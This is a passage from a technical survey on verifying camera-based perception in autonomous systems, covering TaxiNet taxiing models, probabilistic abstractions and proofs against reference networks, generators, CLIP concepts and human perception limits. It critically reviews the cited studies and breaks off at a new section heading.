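and have the controller act on the most dangerous of them. If an estimate of 45 metres to the car ahead could come from a true distance of 30 metres in fog, the controller behaves as though the distance were 30. In practice they don't invert a contract. They train a Bayesian neural network, which gives a range of answers instead of a single one, to predict the possible true states from the estimate.

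Miao and colleagues tested the correction on simulated cruise control that follows a lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead in various weather conditions. The original system violated its safety requirement in 45 scenarios. The correction made 33 of them (73%) safe, and journeys in the corrected scenarios took only 2.8% longer on average. They attributed the other 12 failures to a lack of conformance, meaning that the learned set of possible states did not always contain the true state.

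The correction relies on one state being clearly the most dangerous, so it can be harder to apply than these results suggest. When the only other car is ahead, a shorter distance is always more dangerous, but if another car is close behind, braking for a car that isn't there is dangerous too. Missed detections are also a problem. If the detector sometimes fails to find a car 20 metres ahead in fog, then "nothing detected" is compatible with both an empty road and a car at 20 metres. A controller that always acted on the worse possibility would brake on every empty road in fog. To avoid this, a designer would have to exclude some possibilities, and the guarantee would no longer cover them.

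### The weakest assumption

Contracts start from data about a particular network, but one can also derive the requirement on perception from the rest of the system alone, before anyone has chosen a network. Păsăreanu and colleagues do this for TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet takes a camera image and estimates the aircraft's cross-track error (its distance in metres from the centre line) and heading error (the angle in degrees between its direction and the line).

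Their algorithm models the controller and the aircraft as a finite-state machine. Before running it, they check that the system would be safe with perfect perception, so that any remaining danger comes from wrong estimates.

1. Add an error state, which the machine enters whenever it violates the requirement.
2. Work backwards from the error state. If the aircraft's own motion leads to an error and no further estimate could prevent it, mark the earlier state as an error too.
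3. Merge histories that would look identical to an observer, and treat the merged history as an error if any of its members is one.
4. Permit everything in situations that the controller and aircraft can never reach.
5. Delete the error state. The machine that remains accepts exactly the permitted sequences of true states and estimates.

The algorithm produces the weakest assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that a perception component satisfies this assumption if and only if the complete system meets the requirement, so the assumption doesn't exclude any component that would have been safe. The algorithm doesn't examine the network, so the network's size doesn't matter.

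A simplified TaxiNet model shows what such an assumption permits. It comes from a companion study by Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*. The model divides the taxiway into five bands, from far left to far right, and allows three headings (left, straight and right). The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, with its heading within 35 degrees of the line's direction. At each step the controller steers the aircraft left, straight or right.

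If an aircraft is far to the left and heading left, going straight takes it off the taxiway and turning left exceeds the angle limit, so an estimate is acceptable only if it makes the controller turn right. The estimate "on the centre line, heading left" is acceptable even though the position is wrong by at least one band, but "on the centre line, heading straight" is not.

The test data for TaxiNet show how far this requirement differs from accuracy. The network put only 101 of the 398 images taken from the far left in the correct band, or 25%. It put 38% of them on the centre line, and it misread a left heading as straight 4.3% of the time. If these errors are independent, as the model assumes, then from the far left and heading left the controller fails to turn right with probability $0.382 \times 0.043$, or 1.6%. It therefore takes the correct action 98% of the time despite the network's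 low accuracy on position. In the mirror-image position, far right and heading right, the controller fails to turn back about one time in five, because the network is much worse at recognising a right heading.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also propose using the weakest assumption as a monitor during operation. This monitor needs the aircraft's true state, which other sensors may supply. If they don't, the algorithm can produce a version that uses only the network's estimates. This version is stricter, because it must reject a sequence of estimates if any aircraft movement consistent with them could be unsafe. In the simplified model, where the aircraft starts from a known position and moves predictably, the monitor does something like dead reckoning. Suppose the aircraft starts on the line, heading straight, and the network twice returns "on the line, heading left". After the first estimate,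 the controller turns right, which leaves the aircraft to the right of the line and heading right. Acting on the second estimate would turn it past the limit, so the monitor rejects that estimate. Unlike monitors that share the learned perception, this one has an independent way to track the aircraft, but it works only while the aircraft moves as the model predicts, which a slippery taxiway could prevent.

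### From a table of errors to a probability

TaxiNet doesn't always satisfy the weakest assumption. As Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, contracts can't show how safe a system is once its perception violates them. For that, researchers use a probabilistic abstraction, which replaces the camera and the network with a table that gives the probability of each estimate for each true state.

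The table comes from a confusion matrix, which counts how often the network gave each answer for each true class. In the closed-loop study, Păsăreanu and colleagues obtained these counts for heading using 11,108 images from Boeing. "Straight" means within about 12 degrees of the line.

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
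| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability. For an aircraft that is heading straight, the probability of a correct reading is

$$\frac{4748}{4748+2139+148} = 0.675,$$

and the probabilities of reading it as left or right are 0.304 and 0.021. A second matrix does the same for position.

These rows then enter a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. The probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is the total probability of all the estimates that would cause that move:

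$$\Pr(s \to s') = \sum_{\hat s\,:\,f(s,\pi(\hat s)) = s'} \Pr(\hat s \mid s).$$

Take an aircraft on the centre line, heading straight. The position matrix gives probabilities of 0.842 for reading it as on the line, 0.010 for left of it and 0.148 for right of it. The controller turns right if the network reads "on the line, heading left", or if it reads "left of the line" with a heading of straight or left. The probability of an unnecessary right turn is therefore

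$$0.842 \times 0.304 + 0.010 \times (0.675 + 0.304) = 0.266.$$

An unnecessary left turn has probability 0.121, so the controller correctly goes straight only 61% of the time.

After the mistaken right turn, the aircraft is to the right of the line and heading right. The probability that the controller turns right again and exceeds the angle limit is 0.037. This happens mostly when the network outputs both "on the line" (probability 0.339) and "heading left" (0.107). Starting from the centre line, the probability of exceeding the limit within two decisions is therefore about $0.266 \times 0.037$, or 0.98%. The route through a mistaken left turn adds almost nothing because the network recognises left headings very well. For longer journeys, PRISM, a program that analyses probabilistic models, computes the same sum over every possible path.

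Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a check on each image. They extracted rules from the network that link patterns of activity in its last layers with errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image matches such a pattern, it fails the check and the system takes another picture. After a set number of failures in a row, the system aborts. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed. Accuracy on those images was 76% for heading, up from 70%, and 66% for position, up from 62%.

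Using the probabilities for images that pass reduces the two-decision risk from 0.98% to 0.43%. Over longer journeys, Păsăreanu and colleagues also found lower probabilities of leaving the taxiway and of exceeding the angle limit, and only a very small probability of aborting. But in the model, each new picture has an 82.1% chance of passing regardless of earlier results, so three failures in a row have a probability of 0.6%. In practice, a picture taken a moment after a failure, from the same place and in the same light, will look much the same and probably fail too, so the real system could abort considerably more often.

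The calculation relies on two further assumptions, which Păsăreanu and colleagues state. The test images must be representative, meaning independent draws from the images the aircraft will encounter in each state, and the distribution of those images must not change. Even with representative images, a finite sample gives only approximate probabilities, so they also computed confidence intervals for the final risk. That method couldn't get beyond a horizon of four steps in two hours of computing, and it left out transitions that never occurred in the data. For example, the network never classified an image of a left heading as right, so the model treats that error as impossible, although zero errors in 2,101 images would be compatible with a true rate as high as one in 700.

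### Bright and dark taxiways

The assumption of a fixed distribution fails for TaxiNet because the light changes. Watson and colleagues divided Boeing's images into bright and dark. Heading accuracy was 91% on the bright images and 54% on the dark ones. The pooled accuracy of 70% has a 95% margin of error of less than one percentage point, but it doesn't describe accuracy in either condition.

They built a separate table and a separate Markov chain for each condition, and joined them into scenarios of 20 steps each. Let $x$ be the probabilities of the possible starting states. For a scenario, let the vector $b$ contain the probability of an error from each starting state, and let the matrix $A$ contain the probabilities of ending in each of the other states without an error. The risk over two scenarios is then

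$$x\,b_1 + x\,A_1\,b_2,$$

the chance of an error in the first plus the chance of surviving the first and failing in the second. The table gives the highest risk for any aircraft that starts on the line and heading straight with a probability of at least 0.9.

| Light over the two scenarios | Highest probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
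| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| Pooled images throughout | 0.307 |

An engineer who relied on the pooled model would overestimate the risk in daylight tenfold and underestimate it in the dark by almost half. The pooled model behaves as if the lighting were chosen again at random at every step, but a real aircraft that starts in the dark usually stays in the dark. Watson and colleagues advise treating the absolute figures with caution because the model is so simplified. The contrast between the conditions should be more reliable, since it follows from a large difference in measured accuracy.

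Often nobody knows in advance which conditions will occur, or in what order. Watson and colleagues give a rule that bounds the risk anyway. If every scenario preserves some property of the starting state, and no scenario starting with that property has a risk above $q$, then the risk over $k$ scenarios, in any order, is at most $1-(1-q)^k$. For TaxiNet in a mixture of bright and dark, they find $q = 0.306$, so the bound is 52% after two scenarios. For bright light alone, they prove that $q = 0.01$ holds, which gives a bound below 10% after ten scenarios.

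Their other example is a simulated model race car, whose scenarios are left turns, right turns and straights. Its worst-case risk was 0.338 over four left turns and 0.069 over four right turns. A designer might conclude that the car is fit only for clockwise tracks. The analysis assumes that the controller always has the correct segment type, so it doesn't test whether the car can recognise a left turn, which is itself a perception task.

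### Intervals, and a place nobody has tested

Dividing the data works for conditions that someone has thought of and photographed. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) addresses sampling error and new environments together by replacing each probability in the model with an interval.

With 7,035 images of straight headings, for instance, the probability of 0.675 would become an interval from about 0.66 to 0.69. With only 100 images it would run from about 0.57 to 0.77. The model checker is then free to choose whichever probabilities within the intervals are worst for safety. It also makes the worst choice about where in each discrete cell the system actually is. The resulting model is an interval Markov decision process, and the guarantee has one probability inside another:

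$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\Big[\,\Pr_{\text{runs}}(\text{the run meets } R) \ge 1-\beta\,\Big] \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The inner probability is over runs of the system, of which at most a fraction $\beta$ may fail. The outer probability is over the data sample used to compute the intervals. With probability at most $\alpha$, those intervals miss the true probabilities, and the bound on failures may then be wrong.

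For a new environment, the engineer collects data there and updates a belief about the error probabilities, starting from a uniform prior over distributions. The posterior probability that the new error probabilities lie inside the old intervals is $1-\gamma$. If they do, the bound of $\beta$ still applies, so the engineer can claim with probability $1-\gamma$ that at most a fraction $\beta$ of runs will fail there. A smaller $\alpha$ widens the intervals, which makes a new environment more likely to fit but also worsens the worst case they allow, so the guarantee about failures is weaker.

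Peper and colleagues applied this to mountain car, a standard benchmark in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to get up a hill. A network estimates the car's position from a noisy image, while its speed is known exactly. They divided the positions and speeds into 1,008 tiles and collected 100 images in each. Using the model checker, they showed that the car reaches its goal, at position 0.45, within 200 steps with probability at least 0.9991. They computed this bound for two starting states, position 0.2 at speed 0.07 and position 0.3 at speed 0.06.

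The car starts at top speed in the first case and close to it in the second, and it is well up the hill in both. Under the benchmark's standard physics, it covers the remaining distance in three or four steps even at full reverse throttle. The result therefore shows that the calculation can be done for a system with a camera, but it gives little evidence about whether the network's estimates are good enough. A start at the bottom of the valley, where the car needs many correct decisions in a row, would be a much better test. Peper and colleagues name scalability as the main limitation and say that for systems with complicated motion, one must choose between models that are too cautious and models that are too large.

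Their evidence on new environments comes mainly from a simpler task, in which a simulated agent has to reach a point that it can locate only approximately. In four data sets from the original environment, the reported value of $1-\gamma$ was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten environments where the estimates were heavily biased, it was 0.0000, and the agent's success rate fell to between 2.5% and 51%. So the method recognises large shifts very well. They left out smaller shifts, where an engineer would most need help, because they couldn't say with confidence whether those environments still fitted the model.

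Peper and colleagues compute the fit for each tile and report the median, which is useful as a warning but can't serve as the $\gamma$ in the theorem's guarantee. They chose the median because tiles with little data would otherwise lower the figure. But half the tiles may fit less well than the median, and the theorem requires the new environment to fit the model everywhere at once. If each of 1,008 tiles fitted with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others, the probability that all of them did would be about 0.00004. The same problem affects $\alpha$, since the printed algorithm accounts for the number of possible estimates in a tile but not for the number of tiles. Safety doesn't require a perfect fit everywhere, and most tiles may hardly matter, so Peper and colleagues propose concentrating on the tiles that contribute most to the risk in future work.

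### The list of state variables

Each of these methods begins with someone choosing the variables in $s$. For TaxiNet, these are position and heading. The requirement can then concern only those two variables, so an aircraft proven to stay on the taxiway could still hit another aircraft parked there. Including the distance to the nearest obstacle in $s$ would let the requirement cover such collisions, but the engineers would then need images of obstacles at every distance, a new row for each combination of distance, position and heading, and a network that also estimates this distance.

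Anything left off the list becomes part of the environment $e$, which the simplest of these models treats as fresh random noise at each step. This is reasonable for a flicker in the image but not for darkness, which persists and makes errors more likely throughout. Watson and colleagues could correct for lighting because they suspected that it mattered and had images they could sort by lighting condition. They still assume that only the lighting condition and the discrete state affect the probabilities of the estimates. Miao and colleagues rely on experts to name the important environmental factors, and Hsieh and colleagues accept that some may remain unknown. Comparing new data with the old intervals can reveal that something has changed even if no one has named it, but only if the new data include the change.

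Filling in the confusion matrix also requires the true value of each variable for the test data. An aircraft's distance from a painted line is easy to measure, and in a simulator the true state is known exactly. If the variable is "a pedestrian is in the lane", its true value is a person's judgement about an image, and the "yes" row mixes people walking in daylight with road workers in reflective strips and a woman pushing a bicycle at night. An engineer can still compute a probability for that row and use it in a Markov chain. But the result then depends on the human concept, and any disagreement about who counts as a pedestrian, or any mistake in the labels, affects the final probability.

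## What can stand in for the human concept in a proof or a test?

To prove that a car brakes for every stop sign, an engineer needs a definition of "stop sign" that a computer can apply to a camera image. The definition would have to cover every arrangement of pixels a stop sign can produce, at any distance and angle, in any light, and with any amount of dirt. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) point out that anyone who could write this definition wouldn't need machine learning, because they could program a detector directly from it.

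Researchers have therefore tried substitutes for the human concept: a second network, a generator that turns scene descriptions into images, a model trained on captioned photographs, the known shape of an object, and records of what people recognise. An engineer can use each of these to state a precise claim and check it. But the result is about the substitute, so someone still needs evidence that the substitute agrees with the intended concept.

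### Small changes to pixels

When Xie and colleagues wrote their paper, nearly all proofs about image networks left out the human concept. A typical proof established that a network was robust within a distance $\delta$ of a chosen image, with distance often measured as the largest change in any single pixel.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and $\delta$ is 0.03. If a slight camera movement shifts the picture by one pixel, the pixels along the edge of a white letter on a dark sign jump from nearly 0 to nearly 1. The new photograph is then at a distance of almost 1 from the old one, far outside the region that the proof covers, although most people couldn't tell the two apart.

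A larger $\delta$ doesn't solve this. A uniform mid-grey image has the value 0.5 at every pixel, so it lies within 0.5 of every possible image. A network that was robust at $\delta = 0.5$ around every image would have to give them all the same answer. Requiring robustness around every image fails even for a small $\delta$. A photograph of a stop sign can fade into one of an empty road in 34 steps, each changing no pixel by more than 0.03. A network that was robust at $\delta = 0.03$ around every image couldn't change its answer at any step, so it would have to give both photographs the same answer.

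Engineers therefore prove robustness only around particular images, and a person has to label each one. These proofs still help against an attacker who slightly alters a few pixel values, but a proof for one photograph of a sign doesn't extend to another photograph of the same sign.

### A second network as the reference

Xie and colleagues put a reference model in place of the missing definition. This is a second learned model that the specification uses as a stand-in for the human concept (they call it a specification network). Let $r(x)$ be the reference model's answer to whether image $x$ contains a stop sign, and $n(x)$ the command that the car's own network outputs for that image. The rule becomes

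$$r(x) = \text{yes} \;\Rightarrow\; n(x) = \text{decelerate} \quad \text{for every image } x.$$

Both sides are now outputs of networks, which are long sequences of arithmetic operations, so a constraint solver can check the rule. The solver searches for numbers that satisfy a list of conditions, or shows that none exist. The check has four steps.

1. Give every neuron in both networks a variable for its output, and let the two networks share the variables for the pixels.
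2. For each neuron, add the condition that its variable equals what the network would compute. For a common type of neuron, this is the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise.
3. Add the opposite of the rule: the reference model outputs "yes" and the car's network outputs something other than "decelerate".
4. Run the solver. If no numbers satisfy all the conditions, the rule holds for every image. If some do, the pixel variables contain an image that breaks it.

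(The theorem in the paper has "satisfiable" where this reasoning needs "unsatisfiable".)

For example, suppose an image has a single pixel. The reference model outputs "yes" when the pixel is above 0.6, and the car's network brakes when it is above 0.5. A violation would need a value above 0.6 and at most 0.5, so none exists. If the car's network braked only above 0.7, the solver could return 0.65 as a counterexample.

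Xie and colleagues added this method to Marabou, an existing solver for neural networks, and ran 2,200 verification tasks on handwritten digits and German traffic signs. Only 100 of the tasks checked whether the main network assigns a certain class whenever the reference model detects it, as in the stop-sign rule. The solver proved this property in every traffic-sign task, but it found a counterexample in every digit task except one, which ran out of time after half an hour.

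The remaining 2,100 tasks tested whether the main network was confident on images resembling its training data and whether two networks of different design computed nearly the same function. Neither property held on either data set.

The networks were tiny. For the stop-sign-like property, the main network had three hidden layers of 12 neurons, the reference model had three hidden layers of 5, and the traffic-sign images measured 16 by 16 pixels. Xie and colleagues stress that they wanted to show the method could work, not test how far it scales.

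The paper suggests that the low resolution explains the success on traffic signs, which may be right. Still, success in all 50 traffic-sign tasks is surprising, because the proof has to cover every possible array of pixels, including pure noise, and nobody had trained the networks to satisfy the property. Another possible explanation is that the reference models never output "yes", which would make the property true no matter what the main network did. The paper gives no accuracy figures for its reference models, but running each one on a few hundred labelled signs would show whether it ever outputs "yes".

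A reference model that works well can still share errors with the network under test. Suppose engineers train both networks on summer photographs, and a car then passes 10,000 stop signs, 200 of them partly covered in snow. The reference model detects all 9,800 clear signs and 20 of the snowy ones. The car brakes for all of these and for 30 more snowy signs. Because the car brakes every time the reference model detects a sign, the rule holds and a proof of it would be valid, even though the car drives past 150 stop signs.

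The proof does establish a limit on the car's failures. Any sign that the car misses is one that the reference model misses too, so

$$\Pr[\text{sign present, car doesn't brake}] \;\le\; \Pr[\text{sign present, } r(x) = \text{no}].$$

In the example, the car can miss at most 180 signs in 10,000. But to find that limit, engineers need photographs of signs that people have labelled, and they could use the same photographs to test the car's network directly. That test would give the true figure of 150. For a single network, then, the proof adds little to an ordinary test.

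A reference model would add more if one organisation validated it on a very large collection of photographs, and manufacturers then proved each new version of their software against it. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators and inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV could do the validation.

The reference model's false alarms also become part of the rule. If it outputs "yes" for a stop sign printed on a billboard, the car has to brake for the billboard. A more accurate network that could tell the billboard from a real sign would therefore fail the proof.

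To reduce shared errors, Xie and colleagues advise training the reference model on different data and preferably giving it a different design. If the reference model had learned from winter photographs and detected 160 of the 200 snowy signs, the solver would have found a counterexample, since the car brakes for only 50 of them. This helps with errors that come from the data, but less with signs that are hard for any network to detect.

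Xie and colleagues also use a learned model to stand in for the operating domain. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, and it usually reconstructs images badly when they are unlike its training data. They restrict some proofs to images that the autoencoder reconstructs well. The counterexamples they show for digits are much easier to interpret with this restriction than without it, when many were random noise. But an autoencoder trained on summer photographs might reconstruct snowy signs badly, and the proof would then leave them out.

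### Generating the images from a scene

Instead of asking a network what an image shows, one can start with a known scene and generate the image. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, did this for a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marking. They trained a generator $G$ that takes the distance $d$ in metres and the angle $\theta$ between the car and the line, and produces an image of 16 by 16 pixels. Joining the generator to the perception network $h$ gives a single function from scenes to estimates, and the property to prove is

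$$|h(G(d,\theta)) - d| < 0.25 \quad \text{for every } (d,\theta) \text{ in a given cell.}$$

The solver now searches over two numbers instead of 256 pixel values. Serrano and colleagues divided distances of 0.37 to 3 metres and a range of angles spanning about 11 degrees into 400 cells, each roughly 13 centimetres by half a degree. For each cell, the solver can return a proof that covers the infinitely many scenes in it, a counterexample, or no result. A counterexample is a distance and an angle, so an engineer can tell where the network fails without interpreting a picture.

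Nobody has to judge what the image shows, because it is generated from a specified scene. As with a renderer, the remaining gap is between generated and real images. Serrano and colleagues describe their guarantee as correctness "modulo the learned decoder", where the decoder is their image generator.

In principle, a robustness proof could help to close this gap. Suppose every real image $g(s,e)$ of a scene $s$ lies within a distance $\rho$ of the generated image $G(s)$, and the network's estimate changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between images. Then

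$$|h(g(s,e)) - d| \;\le\; |h(g(s,e)) - h(G(s))| + |h(G(s)) - d| \;<\; L\rho + 0.25.$$

Finding $\rho$ is difficult because it has to cover the worst image in the operating domain, including one with a shadow across the line or rain covering the lens. Serrano and colleagues instead report a similarity score of 0.823 between original and generated images, where 1 means identical. That score doesn't limit how different the worst pair could be. The original images were also simulated, so the score gives no information about a real camera.

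The generator and the perception network learned from the same 10,000 simulated images. If those images contain no worn markings, the perception network hasn't learned to handle them and the generator is unlikely to produce them, so a proof can succeed without covering worn markings.

In a second experiment, Serrano and colleagues added gaps of varying width to the line without including the width among the scene's parameters. They gave the generator extra inputs so that it could learn to reproduce variation the parameters left out. The proof then has to cover a range of those inputs too. This accounts only for variation that appears in the training images.

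A generator for pedestrians would need inputs for build, posture, clothing and much else, and it would still depend on the human concept through the labels on its training images.

### A vocabulary from captions

A reference model usually covers one concept, but models trained on captioned photographs cover thousands. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) uses one such model, CLIP, as a ready-made vocabulary for specifications. CLIP turns an image or a piece of text into a list of 512 numbers, which we can think of as an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions. In training, it learns to make the arrow for a photograph point in nearly the same direction as the arrow for its caption.

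To represent "metallic", Mangal and colleagues average the arrows for phrases such as "a photo of a metallic object". Their specification language, Conspec, then compares the strengths of two concepts in an image. An example is

$$\text{predict}(\text{truck}) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{wheels} > \text{ears},$$

which requires that whenever the network classifies an image as a truck, the image's arrow points more nearly towards "wheels" than towards "ears". The rule is meant to check that the network is choosing "truck" for the right reasons.

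The network they analysed was ResNet18, an image classifier that also represents each image by 512 numbers before its final layer. They fitted a linear map from ResNet's numbers $w$ to CLIP's, $z = Aw + b$, so that CLIP's text arrows could serve as concepts for ResNet. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the arrows for "wheels" and "ears", each scaled to length 1. The length of $z$ cancels from the comparison, so a violation is simply

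$$(Aw+b)\cdot(q_2 - q_1) \;\ge\; 0.$$

This condition is linear in $w$, and the condition that "truck" gets the highest score is too, because ResNet's final layer is linear. A standard solver can therefore search any box of values of $w$ for a violation, and each search took at most a few seconds.

Mangal and colleagues used RIVAL-10, a set of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes with labels for 18 attributes. They counted an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. Trucks have six relevant attributes and twelve irrelevant ones. Comparing each relevant attribute with each irrelevant one gives 72 comparisons for trucks and 522 across all the classes. Before proving anything, they checked how often test images of each class satisfied the comparisons. For trucks, the rates were consistently high, except for comparisons involving "text".

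The formal proofs were less successful. For each class, Mangal and colleagues took the smallest box containing the values of $w$ for all images that ResNet assigned to that class. They found violations of the properties in these boxes, though the violations were smaller when they used only correctly classified images. Dividing the images into groups with similar patterns of neuron activity reduced the violations further, but three of the 21 smaller boxes for trucks and cars had no violations because each contained only one point. They conclude that the properties hold only in small regions.

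Many of the violations may not correspond to any photograph. Suppose the photographs have values of (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1) on two features. The smallest box around them also contains (0, 1), which is unlike all three. With 512 features, almost all of the box is unlike any of the photographs. Mangal and colleagues found that violations were often due to such points, and they call excluding unrealistic inputs an important open problem.

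The proofs start from the 512 numbers, which keeps the computation small but means they don't cover how ResNet gets from pixels to those numbers. If ResNet represents a photograph wrongly, the measured concept strengths are likely to be wrong in the same way, because they are calculated from the same numbers. In one of the paper's examples, ResNet classifies a plane as a ship. CLIP recognises the plane when it processes the photograph itself, but it assigns "ship" to the numbers that the linear map produces from ResNet's representation. A rule linking "ship" to ship-like concepts could therefore hold for this photograph of a plane. Engineers can reduce the risk of shared errors between two separate networks by choosing different data, but this design makes shared errors likely.

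The comparisons are also weaker than they look. "Wheels > ears" doesn't mean that the image contains wheels. One of the two concepts will almost always be stronger, even in a photograph of an empty sky. And the rule depends on what CLIP learned to associate with the word "wheels", which Mangal and colleagues check only by statistics. They acknowledge that their proofs are sound only relative to this interpretation. (Training a separate classifier to read concepts from a network's activations raises related problems, which belong to the inspection of internal representations.)

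### Objects of known shape

For some objects, people can write the definition down. A stop sign, for example, is flat and has standard dimensions. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, represent one as eight polygons and calculate which pixels the polygons would cover from any camera position. They note that other groups train image generators to replace the camera and connect them to a controller so that a verifier can analyse the loop. Their own generator needs no training, because every number in it comes from the sign's shape and the camera's properties.

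For a corner $v$ of a polygon, the generator calculates

$$\lambda = K(Rv + T),$$

where $R$ and $T$ express the rotation and position of the camera relative to the sign, and $K$ contains its focal length and image size. Dividing the first two components of $\lambda$ by the third gives the corner's place in the image. A pixel belongs to the polygon if it lies on the same side of every edge, and combining the polygons gives a black-and-white picture of the sign. An image $x$ then shows the sign if $x = G(s)$ for some camera position and orientation $s$ in the permitted range. This is a definition over pixels, of the kind that Xie and colleagues thought extremely hard if not impossible to write for stop signs in general.

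Santa Cruz and colleagues can give a guarantee because they restrict the problem. The whole sign must be in view, and the image must differ from the ideal picture in at most a set number of pixels. A large object in front of the sign or a general change in the light can exceed that number. Other objects in the scene may intrude only slightly after filtering. A blank octagon looks the same after an eighth of a turn, so orientations that can't be told apart have to be excluded for such a sign. The conditions do at least make clear that the 150 snowy signs would probably be outside the guarantee.

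Within these limits, the generator is accurate. Santa Cruz and colleagues compared its pictures of a slow-vehicle sign with those from a real camera and found that the positions of the sign's corners differed by at most about 3 pixels in 640-by-480 images.

They then trained a network to estimate the camera's position and orientation from generated pictures, and tested it on a grid of positions and orientations. Their main theorem limits the error everywhere in between:

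$$\text{error} \;\le\; (\delta + \eta)(L_G L_h + 1) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\eta$ is the spacing of the grid, $\varepsilon$ is the largest error on the grid, and $\delta$ is the greatest distance between two camera settings that produce the same picture. $L_G$ limits how much the picture changes per unit of camera movement, and $L_h$ limits how much the estimate changes per unit of change in the picture. A setting close to one on the grid should therefore produce a similar picture and a similar estimate.

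The argument has a problem, because no finite $L_G$ exists. Each pixel in the generated picture is either black or white, so it switches suddenly as the camera moves. If $L_G$ were finite, a small enough movement would change less than one pixel, and therefore none. A series of such movements could take the camera anywhere in a connected range without changing the picture. The same reasoning ruled out robustness around every image. Santa Cruz and colleagues describe the generator as a quantiser, which turns continuous positions into discrete pictures, but their proof treats it as continuous.

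Allowing a limited jump in the picture for any small movement would probably repair the theorem, and would add a term to the bound. Until someone does this, the bound needs to be treated with caution. Santa Cruz and colleagues report that estimates from real camera images of a traffic sign agreed with the bound. This is encouraging, but it can't replace the missing step.

The method also takes much longer as the grid gets finer, because a camera's position and orientation take six numbers to describe. With ten values for each number, the grid has a million settings. At the measured time of 3.48 milliseconds per picture of the slow-vehicle sign, generating all the pictures would take about an hour. With twenty values for each number, it would take more than two and a half days.

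Even an exact shape doesn't capture everything people mean by "stop sign" in a traffic rule. A flat, full-size picture of a stop sign on the back of a lorry has the right geometry, but drivers don't have to stop for it. Geometry works very well for locating a known shape, which may be all a designer needs for landing on a runway with known markings, but pedestrians have no standard dimensions to specify.

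### What people can recognise

Engineers can measure how people apply a concept that nobody can define. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's answers, it shouldn't affect a machine's either. They recruited about 2,000 participants online to find out how much change people tolerate.

Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose between "car" and "not car". Some images were originals, and others had one of eight changes: brightness, contrast, blur, artificial frost, random noise, compression, and two kinds of colour change. No participant saw two versions of the same image. For the main data set, ImageNet, Hu and colleagues collected five answers for each image and 80,000 in total.

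They measured the visible change on a scale from 0 to 1, using established formulas that predict how people perceive image quality. They then looked for the point at which people's performance worsened significantly. This gives a separate limit for each of two requirements.

Correctness preservation requires a network to be at least as accurate on changed images as on the originals, as long as the change is within the range where people's accuracy does not drop. Prediction preservation requires the network to keep its own answers as reliably as it does under very slight changes, as long as the change is within the range where people keep giving the same answers. Engineers can check prediction preservation without labelling the test images.

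The two limits can be far apart. For contrast on ImageNet, people's accuracy held up to a change of 0.77, but their answers became less consistent from 0.28. The limits also depend on the images. CIFAR-10, the second data set, has images of much lower resolution, and people tolerated less change in them. These are the limits for accuracy:

| Change | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
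| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |

Hu and colleagues found that their limits carried over to other images from the same data set, but a new camera or a different kind of scene would need a new experiment. Repeating the experiment would not be very burdensome, because the 5,000 answers for one type of change involve only 1,000 seconds of viewing.

They tested 13 networks, and none satisfied the requirements with 95% confidence. One was ResNet50, a larger relative of the network that Mangal and colleagues analysed. Its accuracy was 99.53% on the original images and 99.08% on those with random noise, a drop of 0.0045. The standard deviation of this estimate was 0.0061. To pass with 95% confidence, a network needs the drop plus 1.645 standard deviations to be zero or less, but

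$$0.0045 + 1.645 \times 0.0061 = 0.0145 > 0,$$

so ResNet50 fails. It fails on prediction preservation too, where the sum is $0.0011 + 1.645 \times 0.0045 = 0.0085$.

These failures are weaker evidence against the networks than they seem. A drop of 0.0045 is smaller than its own standard deviation, so the noise may not have reduced accuracy at all. With that much uncertainty, ResNet50 could pass only by being at least one percentage point more accurate on noisy images than on clean ones, which is impossible because it already gets 99.53% of the clean ones right. Hu and colleagues drew the images in batches of 50, and larger batches would reduce the uncertainty. Some networks trained on CIFAR-10 had much larger drops, which are better evidence of a real weakness. In the worst case, changes in contrast reduced accuracy from 99.4% to 91.3%.

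The requirements concern what happens when an image changes, so a network can satisfy them and still be bad at the task. Hu and colleagues illustrate the first requirement with a network that passes despite getting only a third of the original images and a third of the changed ones right. A safety case would also need a minimum accuracy on the original images.

A pass would be a statistical result from sampled images, not a proof about every image. It would also apply only to the types of change in the experiment, whereas a real windscreen can be frosty, dark and dirty at the same time.

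The human limits are also uncertain. Participants have 200 milliseconds to look, but a driver can often look at something for longer and see it move, so drivers can probably cope with more blur or frost than the experiment suggests. Hu and colleagues chose the short time to make the comparison with machines fair, which is a reasonable aim, but a safety standard should depend on what the car has to recognise. In a small experiment, a moderate decline in human accuracy may also not be statistically significant, which widens the tolerated range and makes the machine's test stricter.

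### When people disagree

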